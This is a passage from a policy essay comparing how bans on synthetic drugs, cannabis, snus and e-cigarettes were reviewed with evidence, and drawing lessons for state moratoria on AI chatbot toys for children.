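In May 2014, an election year, Parliament cancelled every interim approval. Newspapers had shown queues outside the remaining shops, and parents had described teenagers who couldn't stop using the drugs. Animal-welfare campaigners had objected that makers would test party drugs on animals. Parliament therefore barred the regulator from relying on animal tests when deciding that a product was safe, but let it use foreign animal tests as evidence that a product was dangerous. The regulator's expert committee thought nobody could show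 low risk without animal tests.

No product has won full approval. The tests would have cost an estimated one to two million New Zealand dollars per product, plus an application fee of NZ$175,000, and after May 2014 makers had no sales to pay for them. Nobody knew how small a risk had to be to count as "low risk", because no application had ever settled the question. Street dealers took over the sale of synthetic cannabis, and the coroner linked between 40 and 45 deaths to it in the year to mid-2018.

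Legislators who add an approval pathway to an AI ban could make the same mistake. If a state required a toymaker to prove that its AI bear was harmless but barred it from giving the bear to a child, the toymaker would be in much the same position as a New Zealand drug maker forbidden to use animal tests.

### What illicit use can show

Bans on drugs never ended their use, and the government gathered evidence from people who used them illegally. Every year a federal survey interviews about 70,000 Americans aged 12 and over about the drugs they take. In the 2022 survey, half of non-medical cannabis users used it on fewer than five days a month, and 30% used it on 20 days or more. HHS combined the survey with records from poison centres, emergency departments, hospitals and death certificates. Even after adjusting for the number of users, cannabis ranked at or near the bottom on most measures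 of serious harm, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine usually ranked at the top.

A harm rate calculated from these records can be too high because some users deny their drug use and some patients' emergencies have other causes. Suppose hospitals record 1,000 cannabis emergencies in a year and the survey estimate is 100,000 users, a rate of 1%. If half of all users deny it to the interviewer, there are actually 200,000 users and the rate is 0.5%. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had cannabis in their blood but came in for something unrelated, the rate falls to 0.35%. The DEA concedes that different kinds of people use each drug, that the rankings vary from one database to another, and that they often don't match the schedules.

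These records are also mostly about harm. People call poison centres about suspected poisonings, not pain relief, so HHS had to look to doctors and trials for evidence of benefit. Doses are usually unknown, since people can tell a survey how many days they smoked but not how many milligrams of THC they inhaled. Police seizures provide some evidence of potency. University of Mississippi chemists who analyse seized cannabis for the government found that its average THC content rose from about 4% in 1995 to about 12% in 2014. These figures describe the cannabis that police seized, not the doses people took.

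Some AI bans would leave much more illicit use to study than others. Software is the easiest product to keep using after a ban. Some people in Italy turned to VPNs when ChatGPT became unavailable there in 2023, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, which its maker publishes for others to run, can keep it on a home computer even if the law changes. A ban on companion chatbots for adults would probably leave many users to survey. Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy, but its residents can still describe their troubles to a general chatbot, and most wouldn't think they were breaking any rule.

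Police face recognition leaves a different kind of record because police departments keep files and must disclose some of them. Such files allowed *The Washington Post* to report in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face-recognition searches since the city's ban. An employer in the European Union who secretly ran emotion-recognition software on staff would be harder to catch, and the staff couldn't report harm from software they didn't know about.

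Banned chatbot toys would leave much less evidence than banned drugs have. Their users are small children who depend on a parent to buy the toy, and most parents won't seek out a banned one when they already have a tablet. A handy parent could build one, as PIRG's testers did in 15 minutes, but nobody would count these homemade toys.

| Record | What it shows about cannabis | What it could show about chatbot toys in California |
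|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Number of users and days of use | Too few owners to say much |
| Hospitals and poison centres | Poisonings and other emergencies | A burn, but seldom the toy's part in it |
| Police seizures | Strength and ingredients | How a seized toy answers questions, while its server still works |

The federal drug survey reaches thousands of cannabis users each year. If 0.5% of Californian families owned an AI toy, a survey of the same size would reach only about 44 of those families. Hospital records of cannabis use depend on laboratory tests for THC in blood, and no such test can show a doctor that an anxious child has spent a year talking to an AI toy.

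Schedule I was also formally more permissive toward research than either toy law, because it allowed approved studies from the start, though they were slow. But cannabis researchers worked under a national ban for decades, and the toys are banned in only two states and remain on sale in most of the country. The toy bans will also expire automatically, whereas cannabis stayed in Schedule I until there was enough evidence to move it.

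## How have bans on snus and e-cigarettes been reviewed?

Snus is moist ground tobacco that users hold under the lip, loose or in a small sachet. The European Community banned its sale in 1992. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, its accession treaty let Swedish shops continue to sell snus, provided that Sweden kept it out of the other member states. Researchers therefore had a lawful market to study throughout the ban, unlike American cannabis researchers, who had none until states broke with federal law. EU legislators renewed the snus ban in 2001 and 2014, and the EU's highest court has upheld it twice.

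The European Court of Justice's *Arnold André GmbH & Co. KG v Landrat des Kreises Herford* (2004) quotes the reasons legislators gave in 1992 for banning tobacco sachets. They said the sachets were new in most of Europe, appealed to young people, who might become addicted to nicotine, and "cause cancer of the mouth in particular". Two countries had already banned the sachets and a third was about to, and legislators expected the different national rules to obstruct trade. The law left cigarettes and chewing tobacco on sale and, unlike the toy moratoria, had no sunset clause.

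### What Sweden's exemption revealed

Swedes had used snus for centuries, but cigarettes nearly replaced it. *Using data on snus use in Sweden to compare different modelling approaches* reports that snus made up over two-thirds of Swedish tobacco sales by weight in 1925, about 20% in 1965, and over half in recent years. Men account for most of the revival. *Snus cessation patterns* reports that 22.6% of men and 4.6% of women use snus daily.

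Smoking fell as snus returned. Tobacco Reporter's *Snus benefits questioned* (2018) puts the EU average for daily smoking at 24%, with Sweden by far the lowest. *Tobacco harm reduction* cites a 2004 estimate that almost 200,000 fewer people a year would die from smoking if men in the 15 countries then in the EU smoked as little as Swedish men. If women in those countries smoked at the same rate as Swedish women, there would be only 1,100 fewer deaths.

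People who credit snus for Swedish men's low tobacco death rates rely heavily on the contrast between Swedish men and women. Both lived under the same tobacco taxes, advertising rules and health campaigns, but only the men took up snus in large numbers. *Mortality attributable to tobacco among men in Sweden and other European countries* adds that Sweden's tobacco policies scored only modestly on a European scale, so they seem unlikely to explain why the men's rates are the lowest in the EU.

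The contrast between Swedish men and women has weakened over time. By 2018 about 7% of each smoked daily, according to Sweden's Public Health Agency, although few of the women used snus. Women had reached that rate mostly without snus, and some of the men might also have quit or avoided smoking without it.

Studies of individual smokers also leave it unclear whether snus helps people quit. In a 2006 study, Lars Ramström and Jonathan Foulds found that 88% of male smokers who later took up daily snus had stopped smoking daily, compared with 56% of those who never took it up. But the men who took up snus may already have decided to quit. Only a randomised trial could separate the effect of snus from the effect of that decision, and the few trials of snus were small. Tobacco companies have also paid for much of the research favourable to snus, so reviewers have had reason to be sceptical of it.

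To estimate how many Swedish men would have died without snus, a researcher has to assume what they would have done instead. One method in *Using data on snus use in Sweden* gives Sweden the average death rates of seven European countries with similar overall tobacco use, then adjusts for differences in deaths unrelated to smoking. The estimate depends on whether Sweden without snus would have resembled those countries, which Swedish records cannot show.

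### What the EU's judges did with the evidence

When the Court of Justice reviews an EU law on a complex scientific subject, it asks only whether the law is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, so it didn't have to decide whether snus had saved lives.

The 2004 case began when a German district ordered the company Arnold André to stop selling three brands of snus. The company argued that the science had changed, since some experts had disputed the link with mouth cancer since 1999 and the EU itself had adopted a more general health warning for oral tobacco in 2001. The European Court of Justice replied that experts still disagreed about mouth cancer and about whether smokers would switch to snus. It concluded that the science available in 2001 did not show that snus presented no danger, a test that no tobacco product could pass. The judges also refused to count Sweden when deciding whether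 snus was new to the market, because its accession treaty had exempted it from the ban.

The manufacturer Swedish Match challenged the EU's snus ban again after its 2014 renewal, supported by the consumer charity New Nicotine Alliance. At the hearing, the European Parliament's lawyer attributed Sweden's low smoking rate to "healthy living". The Council, which represents the member governments, suggested that fathers on parental leave smoked less around their children. Tobacco Reporter noted that Norway's government supported the ban although snus is legal in Norway, where smoking had halved in ten years to 11%.

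The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-151/17* (2018) summarises the opinion that the court's adviser gave before it ruled. He considered it unproven that snus helps people to stop smoking. He also said the EU could ban snus and leave cigarettes on sale, although cigarettes are more dangerous, because a ban on cigarettes would probably create a black market.

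In November 2018 the judges accepted that snus is less harmful than smoking but upheld the ban. *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court* (2019), a commentary on the case, explains that they applied the precautionary principle in an unusual way. The principle normally lets a government act before it is sure that a hazard exists. Here the hazard was established, but the effects of ending the ban were uncertain. Smokers might switch to snus, or young people who would never have smoked might take it up. The judges left the decision to legislators, so this uncertainty became a reason to keep the ban. Legislators could have used the same uncertainty to justify banning snus if it had been legal.

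Better Swedish studies could hardly have changed the ruling. The EU's scientific committee had found that the link between smokeless tobacco and quitting differs between populations, so success in Sweden would not show how Spaniards would respond. The New Nicotine Alliance also argued that the ban violated smokers' right to health by denying them a safer substitute. The judges replied that even if smokers were proven to switch, they would still have other ways to quit. The commentary calls this conclusion unfortunate, since banning the best available quitting aid would surely harm smokers' health. Swedish Match concluded that lifting the ban was now essentially a political matter.

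The political dispute has since moved to nicotine pouches, which look and work like snus sachets but contain no tobacco leaf, so the 1992 definition doesn't cover them. The Examination's *EU countries clash over nicotine pouch taxes, stalling broader tobacco talks* (2026) puts the global pouch market at roughly $7 billion and reports that Sweden blocked an EU minimum tax on pouches in summer 2026. In October, eight member states asked for the right to ban pouches (Colliander, 2026, *EU-länder vill kunna förbjuda vitt snus*). The European Commission plans to revise its tobacco rules but would not confirm that a proposal would appear in December (Clearing the Air, *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*). Snus itself remains illegal in the EU outside Sweden.

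### Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom

Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, banned the sale, import and advertising of e-cigarettes in August 2009, when they had existed for only a few years. Its resolution let manufacturers apply for registration by submitting toxicological and other scientific tests, but none has won approval.

Anvisa's review of the ban began in 2019 and took about five years. Gomes (2022), in *Voto nº 207/2022/SEI/DIRE3/ANVISA*, presented the board with an analysis of the ban's effects and the alternatives to it. In July 2022 the board unanimously approved that report, which concluded that the ban should stay (Freitas, 2024, *Voto nº 86/2024/SEI/DIRE2/ANVISA*). Anvisa then invited public comments from December 2023 to February 2024, and in April 2024 all five directors voted to keep the ban.

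Most of the health evidence came from abroad, since Brazil had no lawful users to follow. Antonio Barra Torres, the director who led the review, cited documents from the World Health Organization and the EU, the position of the American FDA, and letters from Brazilian medical associations.

A 2023 telephone survey estimated that 4 million people in Brazil had tried e-cigarettes despite the ban, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Anvisa tem maioria para manter proibição de cigarros eletrônicos* (2024). The local head of communications for Philip Morris, quoted in Diário do Noroeste's *Anvisa publica resolução que proíbe cigarro eletrônico no Brasil*, said that the ban had failed and that these people deserved a regulated product. Anvisa disagreed, and its *Resolução da Diretoria Colegiada* (2024) extended the ban to manufacture, distribution, storage and transport. The survey figure couldn't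 settle the argument because it doesn't show how many of these people were smokers, how many stopped smoking or how many fell ill. The ban has no expiry date, and tobacco companies are still lobbying against it, according to the health campaign group ACT's *Por que não se sustentam os argumentos da indústria sobre comércio ilícito*.

Australia tried to allow e-cigarettes only as medicines. From October 2021 vaping nicotine legally required a prescription, but shops sold disposable vapes illegally. The share of Australians aged 14 and over who vaped rose from 2.5% in 2019 to 7% in 2022–23, according to the government's household survey. The government blocked imports in early 2024 and from July allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes. Since October 2024 adults have been able to buy them from a pharmacist without a prescription, in tobacco, mint or menthol flavour. Unlike Brazil, Australia has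 a small legal supply that involves a health professional, but most vapers have kept buying elsewhere.

The United Kingdom let ordinary shops sell e-cigarettes under limits on nicotine strength, and its public health agencies commissioned eight evidence reports, the last in 2022. The 2015 report included an expert panel's estimate that vaping is around 95% less harmful than smoking. An editorial in *The Lancet* objected that the panel, led by David Nutt, had little hard evidence for this figure. The last report, by a team at King's College London, concluded more cautiously that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term, and that people who have never smoked shouldn't start.

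Because e-cigarettes were legal to sell, British researchers could also run trials in ordinary stop-smoking clinics. In 2019 Peter Hajek and colleagues reported on a trial that randomly assigned 886 smokers to e-cigarettes or to products such as nicotine patches. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group and 9.9% of the other group had stopped smoking. Among those who had stopped, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using their assigned products. How a regulator judges these results will depend on whether it is more concerned about smoking deaths or addiction.

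| | Brazil | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful supply in 2026 | None | Pharmacies only | Ordinary shops, to adults |
| Main evidence on health | Foreign studies and official reports | Foreign studies and a commissioned review | Eight commissioned reports and British trials |
| Evidence on local use | Surveys of illicit users | Surveys, mostly of illicit users | Surveys of lawful users |
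| Recent direction | Wider ban, stricter enforcement | Easier pharmacy access, tighter imports | No disposable vapes, new tax on vaping liquid |

The three governments could read the same studies. A 2022 Australian National University review commissioned by Australia found that non-smokers who vape are about three times as likely as other non-smokers to take up smoking, and Australian officials treated this as a warning. British reviewers knew of this association but stressed another explanation, that teenagers who like to try things are more likely both to vape and to smoke. They also pointed out that smoking among British teenagers fell as vaping spread.

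Britain has also become stricter. Its surveys showed the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who vape rising from 3.3% in 2021 to 7% in 2022. Ministers banned disposable vapes from June 2025, partly because of litter, and set a tax of £2.20 per 10 millilitres of vaping liquid to begin in October 2026. Brazilian officials knew less about teenage vaping there, and had no legal sales left to ban because the remaining trade was already illegal.

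### The American test for new nicotine products

The United States uses an authorisation pathway instead of a ban. Under a 2009 statute, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to consider the whole population, weighing the chance that existing tobacco users will stop against the chance that non-users will start.

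Suppose that *s* smokers switch completely to the new product, *y* young people who would never have smoked start using it, and the product does a fraction *v* of the damage of smoking. Counting the damage from smoking as 1, the net gain is

*s* × (1 − *v*) − *y* × *v*.

Each smoker who switches makes up for three young people who start using the new product if *v* is 25%, but only one if *v* is 50%. This calculation leaves out any of those young people who later smoke, which would make the result worse. *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011* describes a 2007 model that did a similar calculation for Australia, where snus was banned. In that model, lifting the ban would do net harm only if 14 to 25 people who had never smoked took up snus for every would-be smoker who chose it instead of cigarettes. That ratio corresponds to a *v* of about 4% to 7%.

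The statute sets no such ratio, and the FDA worked out its own standard while e-cigarettes were already on sale. It extended the 2009 law to them in 2016 and gave makers until September 2020 to apply. They applied for more than six million products, mostly bottles of flavoured liquid in different sizes and strengths.

Since sweet flavours attract teenagers, the FDA decided that a flavoured product had to help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one would. It wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or equally strong evidence. It sent thousands of refusals to small companies that had no such evidence. Two of them, Triton and Vapetasia, sued, saying that the FDA had told applicants long-term studies would probably be unnecessary and then refused them for having none. A federal appeals court agreed in January 2024.

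In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the main part of that decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the FDA's refusals were sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance, in which the agency had never promised to accept weaker evidence. The FDA had also declined to read the companies' plans for keeping their products away from children, and the justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether that mistake mattered.

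By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all flavoured with tobacco or menthol. New Zealand's pathway for new drugs never approved anything. The two outcomes differed partly because big American tobacco companies could pay for studies and had millions of customers to study. American shops also sold thousands of unauthorised vapes, many imported from China, so researchers there had plenty of illicit use to measure.

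### When vapers lose their flavours, do they smoke?

In the toy example, displacement would mean that a child who loses a talking bear spends more time with a chatbot on a tablet. Nicotine researchers have tried to measure displacement after states and cities banned flavoured e-cigarettes, and have found that a sound method can easily go wrong.

San Francisco banned the sale of all flavoured tobacco in 2018. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales* (Friedman, 2021) compared high school students under 18 there with those in seven other school districts, using surveys taken every two years from 2011 to 2019. The analysis covered 95,843 students, 9,225 of them in San Francisco. Smoking followed similar trends in both groups until the ban. In the 2019 survey, 6.2% of San Francisco's students had smoked in the past month, compared with 2.8% in the other districts.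 After adjusting for age, sex, race and other tobacco policies, Friedman estimated that the ban had more than doubled the odds of smoking, with a range of 1.4 to 3.5 times.

Critics then checked when the students had filled in the survey. Friedman had counted a ban as in force if it applied on 1 January of the survey year, because the published data have no interview dates and the survey normally takes place in spring. Tan, Winickoff and Liu report in *When They Can't Buy Flavored Tobacco, Kids Are Less Likely to Smoke* that San Francisco's students answered in November and December 2018. The law had taken effect in July, but the city didn't begin enforcing it until January 2019, and only 17% of shops were complying in December. If those survey dates are right, most students surveyed "after" the ban could still buy flavoured vapes.

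The critics' own evidence is thinner than they suggest. *Youth tobacco use before and after flavoured tobacco sales restrictions in Oakland* (Liu, Hartman, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports that vaping and smoking both fell in a neighbouring city where the restriction was already being enforced, but the falls were not statistically significant (Medical Xpress, 2022). One of the critics, Jonathan Winickoff, is a paid expert witness against tobacco companies. According to *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, a review of the research, Friedman replied that the study they criticised had used the date the law took effect, and that the association still held. The association may well hold, but the law is unlikely to have caused it if four in five shops were ignoring the law.

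State-level studies compare more places over longer periods after the bans. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, used surveys of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 from 2016 to 2023. State limits on flavours were associated with a 3.6 percentage point fall in daily vaping and a 2.2 point rise in daily smoking, relative to states without limits. On those figures, the bans are harmful on balance unless vaping is more than 61% as harmful as smoking (2.2 divided by 3.6). The expert estimates that Friedman and colleagues cite average 37%.

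Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, studied six states that restricted e-cigarette flavors. In 2023, the smoking rate among people aged 18 to 24 in those states was 3.2 percentage points higher than the trend in other states predicted. The rate among high school students was also higher than predicted in 2021, by 1.8 points, but by 2023 the difference was no longer significant.

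Smoking fell everywhere, so the size of any excess in the six states depends on how the declines are compared. Among young adults, smoking fell from 6.7% to 3.8% in the six states between 2019 and 2023, and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The decline was 2.9 percentage points in the six states and 5.8 in the others, which looks like a large shortfall. In proportional terms, however, smoking fell by 43% in the six states and 48% in the others. Had the six states matched that 48%, their rate would have been about 3.5% instead of 3.8%, a difference of 0.3 points. Neither calculation is plainly the right one. Friedman and colleagues still found more smoking after dropping the ten states with the most smokers in 2016, which suggests that the starting level doesn't fully explain the result.

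A 2026 study by Giovanni Appolon and colleagues examined local flavour bans in California, using surveys of 2.8 million students across 483 local jurisdictions from 2017 to 2022. Glantz (2026) reprints its abstract in a blog post, *Local flavor bans followed by big drops in youth e-cig use*. The bans were associated with a 2.4-point fall in vaping and a 0.2-point change in smoking, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four years after a ban, vaping was 9.3 points lower, but that figure can come only from places that banned flavours by 2018, so it rests on a few early adopters that may be unusual.

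| Study | Who | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Students under 18, one city with a ban | Not analysed | Odds 2.24 times as high |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ages 18 to 29, state limits | Daily use down 3.6 points | Daily use up 2.2 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 18 to 24, six states, 2023 | Down 6.0 points, not significant | Up 3.2 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | High school students, six states, 2023 | Down 2.7 points, not significant | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
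| Appolon and colleagues | Californian students, local bans | Down 2.4 points | Up 0.2 points, not significant |

Age may account for part of the disagreement. Many people in their twenties already smoke or used to, so cigarettes are the obvious substitute when vapes become less pleasant, while few schoolchildren now smoke. The evidence that some young adults switch from vapes to cigarettes is fairly strong, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for schoolchildren is weak, and San Francisco's result shouldn't carry much weight.

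All these studies needed surveys that covered both products before and after the law changed. Before its ban begins, California would need to ask families how much time their children spend with talking toys and with chatbot apps. A survey that starts afterwards can't show what replaced the toys.

### What a later reviewer could use

Sweden supplied decades of evidence partly because it kept good records. Between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, a health service for construction workers recorded the tobacco habits of several hundred thousand men. Every Swede has a personal identity number, so researchers could link those records to the national registers of cancers and deaths. American states other than California will keep AI toys on sale, as Sweden did with snus, but no state records which children own one. Californian legislators who hope to learn from Texas will need somebody to collect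 that information there.

Regulators can disagree even when they have good records. In 2015, after reviewing Swedish studies among other evidence, the FDA authorised eight of Swedish Match's snus products for sale. In October 2019, less than a year after the European judgment, it let the company tell American customers that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and several other illnesses. The FDA had to judge whether the claim was true and would benefit the population, while the European judges had to decide only whether legislators had made an obvious mistake. In 2030 a legislature could likewise use the same studies to keep or lift the ban on the toys, depending on whether the ban's supporters or its opponents have to prove their case.

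Studying the health effects of snus took far longer than any AI moratorium is likely to last. Legislators cited mouth cancer in 1992, and experts were still arguing about it in 2001. In 2007, a study of about 280,000 construction workers found that snus users who had never smoked had twice the usual risk of pancreatic cancer. Ten years later, researchers combined nine Swedish studies of more than 420,000 men and found no increase in that risk. A 2020 analysis of men who had never smoked found a death rate 28% higher among snus users, which may reflect other differences in how they live. *Snus*, a review that favours the product, describes four to five decades of wide use as long enough for such research. E-cigarettes have been on sale for about half that time, so estimates of their cancer risk still depend mainly on measurements of chemicals in vapers' blood and urine.

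Some effects of a talking toy would appear much sooner than cancer does. A study could detect a change in sleep within weeks and a change in loneliness within a school year. But if a four-year-old in Texas gets an AI bear in December 2026, nobody will know until the late 2030s whether the toy affected how that child makes friends as a teenager.

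## Can evidence be borrowed from other places or similar products?

The EU's scientific advisers doubted that other countries would repeat Sweden's experience with snus. Legislators who review a toy ban in 2030 will have the same doubt about any study from outside their state, and a similar one about studies of products that only resemble the toys, such as chatbot apps. Statisticians address both problems with *transport*, which means applying a result found in one population or product to another after adjusting for the differences.

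### Adjusting for who uses the toy

Suppose that a chatbot toy harms 4% of the children aged 3 to 5 who use it and 1% of those aged 6 to 12. In a foreign market where a quarter of the users are in the younger group, researchers would find a harm rate of 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 1%, or 1.75%. If 60% of the users at home would be in the younger group, the home market should expect 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1%, or 2.8%. In general,

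home harm rate = Σ *h*(*a*) × *w*(*a*),

where *h*(*a*) is the rate at which the toy harms age group *a* abroad, *w*(*a*) is that group's share of the users at home, and Σ means adding up over the age groups.

This adjustment can change the decision. If 20% of children benefited from the toy and an injury counted ten times as much as a gain, the toy would do more good than harm as long as the harm rate stayed below 2%. Selling it would therefore be worthwhile abroad but not at home, even though its effect on children of any given age is the same in both places.

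A state with a complete ban has no users whose ages it can record, so it has to estimate what those ages would be. It could use the ages that parents entered in the toys' apps before the ban, or the ages of users in a state that still allows the toys. A rough estimate may be enough, because with these figures the toy does more harm than good whenever more than a third of its users are under six. The foreign figures are harder to replace. They are usable only if the researchers abroad recorded each child's age and separated the harm the toy caused from the harm that would have happened anyway.

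Populations can differ in more than age, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) sets out a general method for dealing with such differences. An analyst draws a diagram of what affects what, marks the factors that may differ between the two places, and uses it to work out whether results from one place can answer a question about the other. The analyst can do this before anybody collects data, and it also shows what to measure in each place. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) adds a procedure that finds a formula for calculating the answer whenever one exists. If it finds none, a legislature should not pay for the foreign study unless somebody can defend stronger assumptions. The formula will be wrong if the person drawing the diagram forgets, for example, that the foreign toys run on a different model.

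Reweighting can correct for a different mix of children, but not for a factor that changes the harm rate within each age group and is the same for every child abroad. Language is one such factor, because a toy's filters may work better in Mandarin than in English. The model is another. 新华网's *从玩具到伙伴 AI玩具“玩”出新赛道* (2026) reports that Fuzozo, a palm-sized Chinese companion toy, uses ByteDance's Doubao model among others, whereas three of the four toys that PIRG tested in 2025 ran on some version of ChatGPT. Parents' habits matter too, since a child who talks to a toy in the kitchen beside a grandparent may fare differently from one who talks to it alone at night. Privacy rules can change the product, because a toy whose maker must delete conversations quickly can't store a child's secrets for months. Chinese law also restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, so American researchers might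 never see the transcripts.

Researchers can add language to the formula, just as they added age, if some children abroad use the toy in English and others in Mandarin, but not if all of them use it in Mandarin. If English-language filters failed so often that both age groups' harm rates doubled, the true rate at home would be 5.6%, and more data on Chinese children using the toy in Mandarin would not reveal it.

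### Where the toys are still on sale

China makes about 70% of the world's toys and has a fast-growing market for AI ones. Xinhua's *AI "pets" for China's lonely carve out market of their own* (2026) reports online sales of 850 million yuan (about $125 million) in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Makers say they have sold more than 300,000 Fuzozos and more than 100,000 Loona robots, and an AI version of the cartoon character Lazy Goat has had more than 100,000 orders this year.

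Estimates of the whole market differ widely. IT之家's *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026) cites a forecast of 34.2 billion yuan for 2026. At the pace of the first half, online sales would total about 1.7 billion yuan for the year, a twentieth of the forecast. The forecast probably includes shop sales and many products that people in California wouldn't call chatbot toys.

Many Chinese buyers are also adults. Xinhua's main example is Chen Yuechong, who owns three Fuzozos and dresses them. If even one Fuzozo in ten went to a child, there would be about 30,000 young users, several times the 6,500 that a study of loneliness would need. But sales figures don't show who plays with a toy, and the formula requires users' ages.

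China regulates AI companions instead of banning them. Five government departments issued measures that took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to keep up an emotional relationship with the user (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a Japanese translation). Providers must assess safety, guard against addiction and give minors extra protection (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026, a law firm's briefing). Two days after the measures took effect, 界面's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026) reported that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the requirements.

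Three months later, consumer associations in Guangxi, Yunnan and Guizhou published tests of 15 AI toys that their staff had bought online as ordinary customers. 顾 (2026), in *AI玩具比较试验，智能交互与未成年人保护成消费痛点*, reports that all 15 met the national standards for physical safety. Only four had a full set of parental controls, such as time limits, although five had gained some protections through updates since the new rules. Seven, including Fuzozo, were poor at recognising and blocking risky questions. Ten of the 15 still received four or five stars overall, including at least two of those seven. In a noisy room, with the tester three metres away, seven toys responded properly less than three-quarters of the time, so they might miss a child saying "I'm sad".

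Like PIRG's tests, these establish hazards. The associations didn't follow any children, so a Californian legislator could use the findings to decide which safeguards to require, but not to estimate how many children the toys harm.

British children are a closer match for Californian ones, at least in language. The Cambridge team watched its 14 children in Britain, so a Californian reviewer could use its findings on misheard speech with little adjustment. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. One was a plush bunny that offered conversation in 66 languages and could copy a parent's voice. It gave sexual answers to an adult posing as a young child, according to the campaign group Alliance 4 Children, and the government is investigating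 it. On 20 November, 52 MPs and peers asked the business secretary to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*).

Chinese makers also export to the European Union, where rules may soon tighten. In September the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid imitating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule would also apply to general chatbots. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve the proposal.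 The EU has already adopted a separate toy-safety regulation, which will require makers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. It applies from August 2030, the month when California would have to pass any renewal, so the first assessments will probably come too late for that vote.

The other American states are the best source of evidence for California and New York. About five in six Americans live in them, and their children use the same brands of toy under the same federal privacy law. But retailers are restricting sales in these states before legislators do. Amazon's removal of eight brands in late November and early December reduced the supply in Texas as well as in California. When the Californian ban begins, Amazon will stop selling the toys there, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Walmart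 told Giella that it blocks AI toys that fail its certification requirements, while eBay had not followed Amazon by 3 December. A bill in the Pennsylvania House proposes a three-year moratorium.

Amazon's approval process will also affect the remaining evidence. From 2027, Texan children will mostly have toys that passed some retailer's screening, and those toys may be safer than the ones on sale in 2025. Evidence from them could therefore understate the harm of an unregulated market. It might still be the right evidence for a legislature considering replacing its ban with a standard, since the standard would also keep out some bad toys.

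### Who takes the risk

A good study of children in Texas could be almost as useful to California as to Texas, but only Texan children would bear the risk. Each state therefore gains if another state keeps the product legal.

Suppose two similar states each value an answer at 10, and a state loses 5 by keeping the toys on sale long enough to get it. If one state stays open, it gains 5 and the other gains 10. If both ban the toys, neither gains anything. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*, after a 1985 paper by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. If each state has to guess what the other will do, the standard solution is for each to ban the toys half the time, so both ban them a quarter of the time. Adding more states makes a ban everywhere more likely, because each state relies more on the others. With 50 states, each bans the toys about 99% of the time, and the chance that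 all 50 ban them is about 49%.

Real governments are unlikely to end up there, because they have other reasons to allow the toys. Guangdong, China's largest toymaking province, wants AI toys to make up more than 30% of its toy products by 2027, and the national industry ministry calls them a "new engine" for the industry. Some American legislators will think parents should decide. The more likely failure is that several places allow the toys but none keeps useful records, so children are exposed to the risk without anyone learning what the effects are.

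It also matters which places still allow the toys. California would lose more useful evidence from a ban in Britain than from one in a country whose toys speak another language and run on different models. Evidence from two places is more useful than evidence from one. If the harm rates for each age group were the same in Texas and Britain, researchers would have some reason to expect the same rates in California. If the rates differed, researchers would know that something besides age mattered and could look for it.

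J. Paul Wright, whose group Alliance 4 Children exposed the bunny, wants Britain to follow New York and California so that children in London are as safe as children in New York. If every government kept the toys off sale until they were proven safe, no child would run a risk for the benefit of children elsewhere. But the proof would have to come from trials of the toys or from similar products.

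### Products that resemble a talking bear

A talking bear gives a small child a toy with a language model, a voice and a friendly character. The most similar legal products each have some of these features.

| Product | What it shares with the bear | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | language model, long conversations, often a character | small children as its main users, a body to hold |
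| Smart speaker | voice, small children among its users | a character sold as a friend |
| Earlier connected doll | voice, character, body, small children | a language model |

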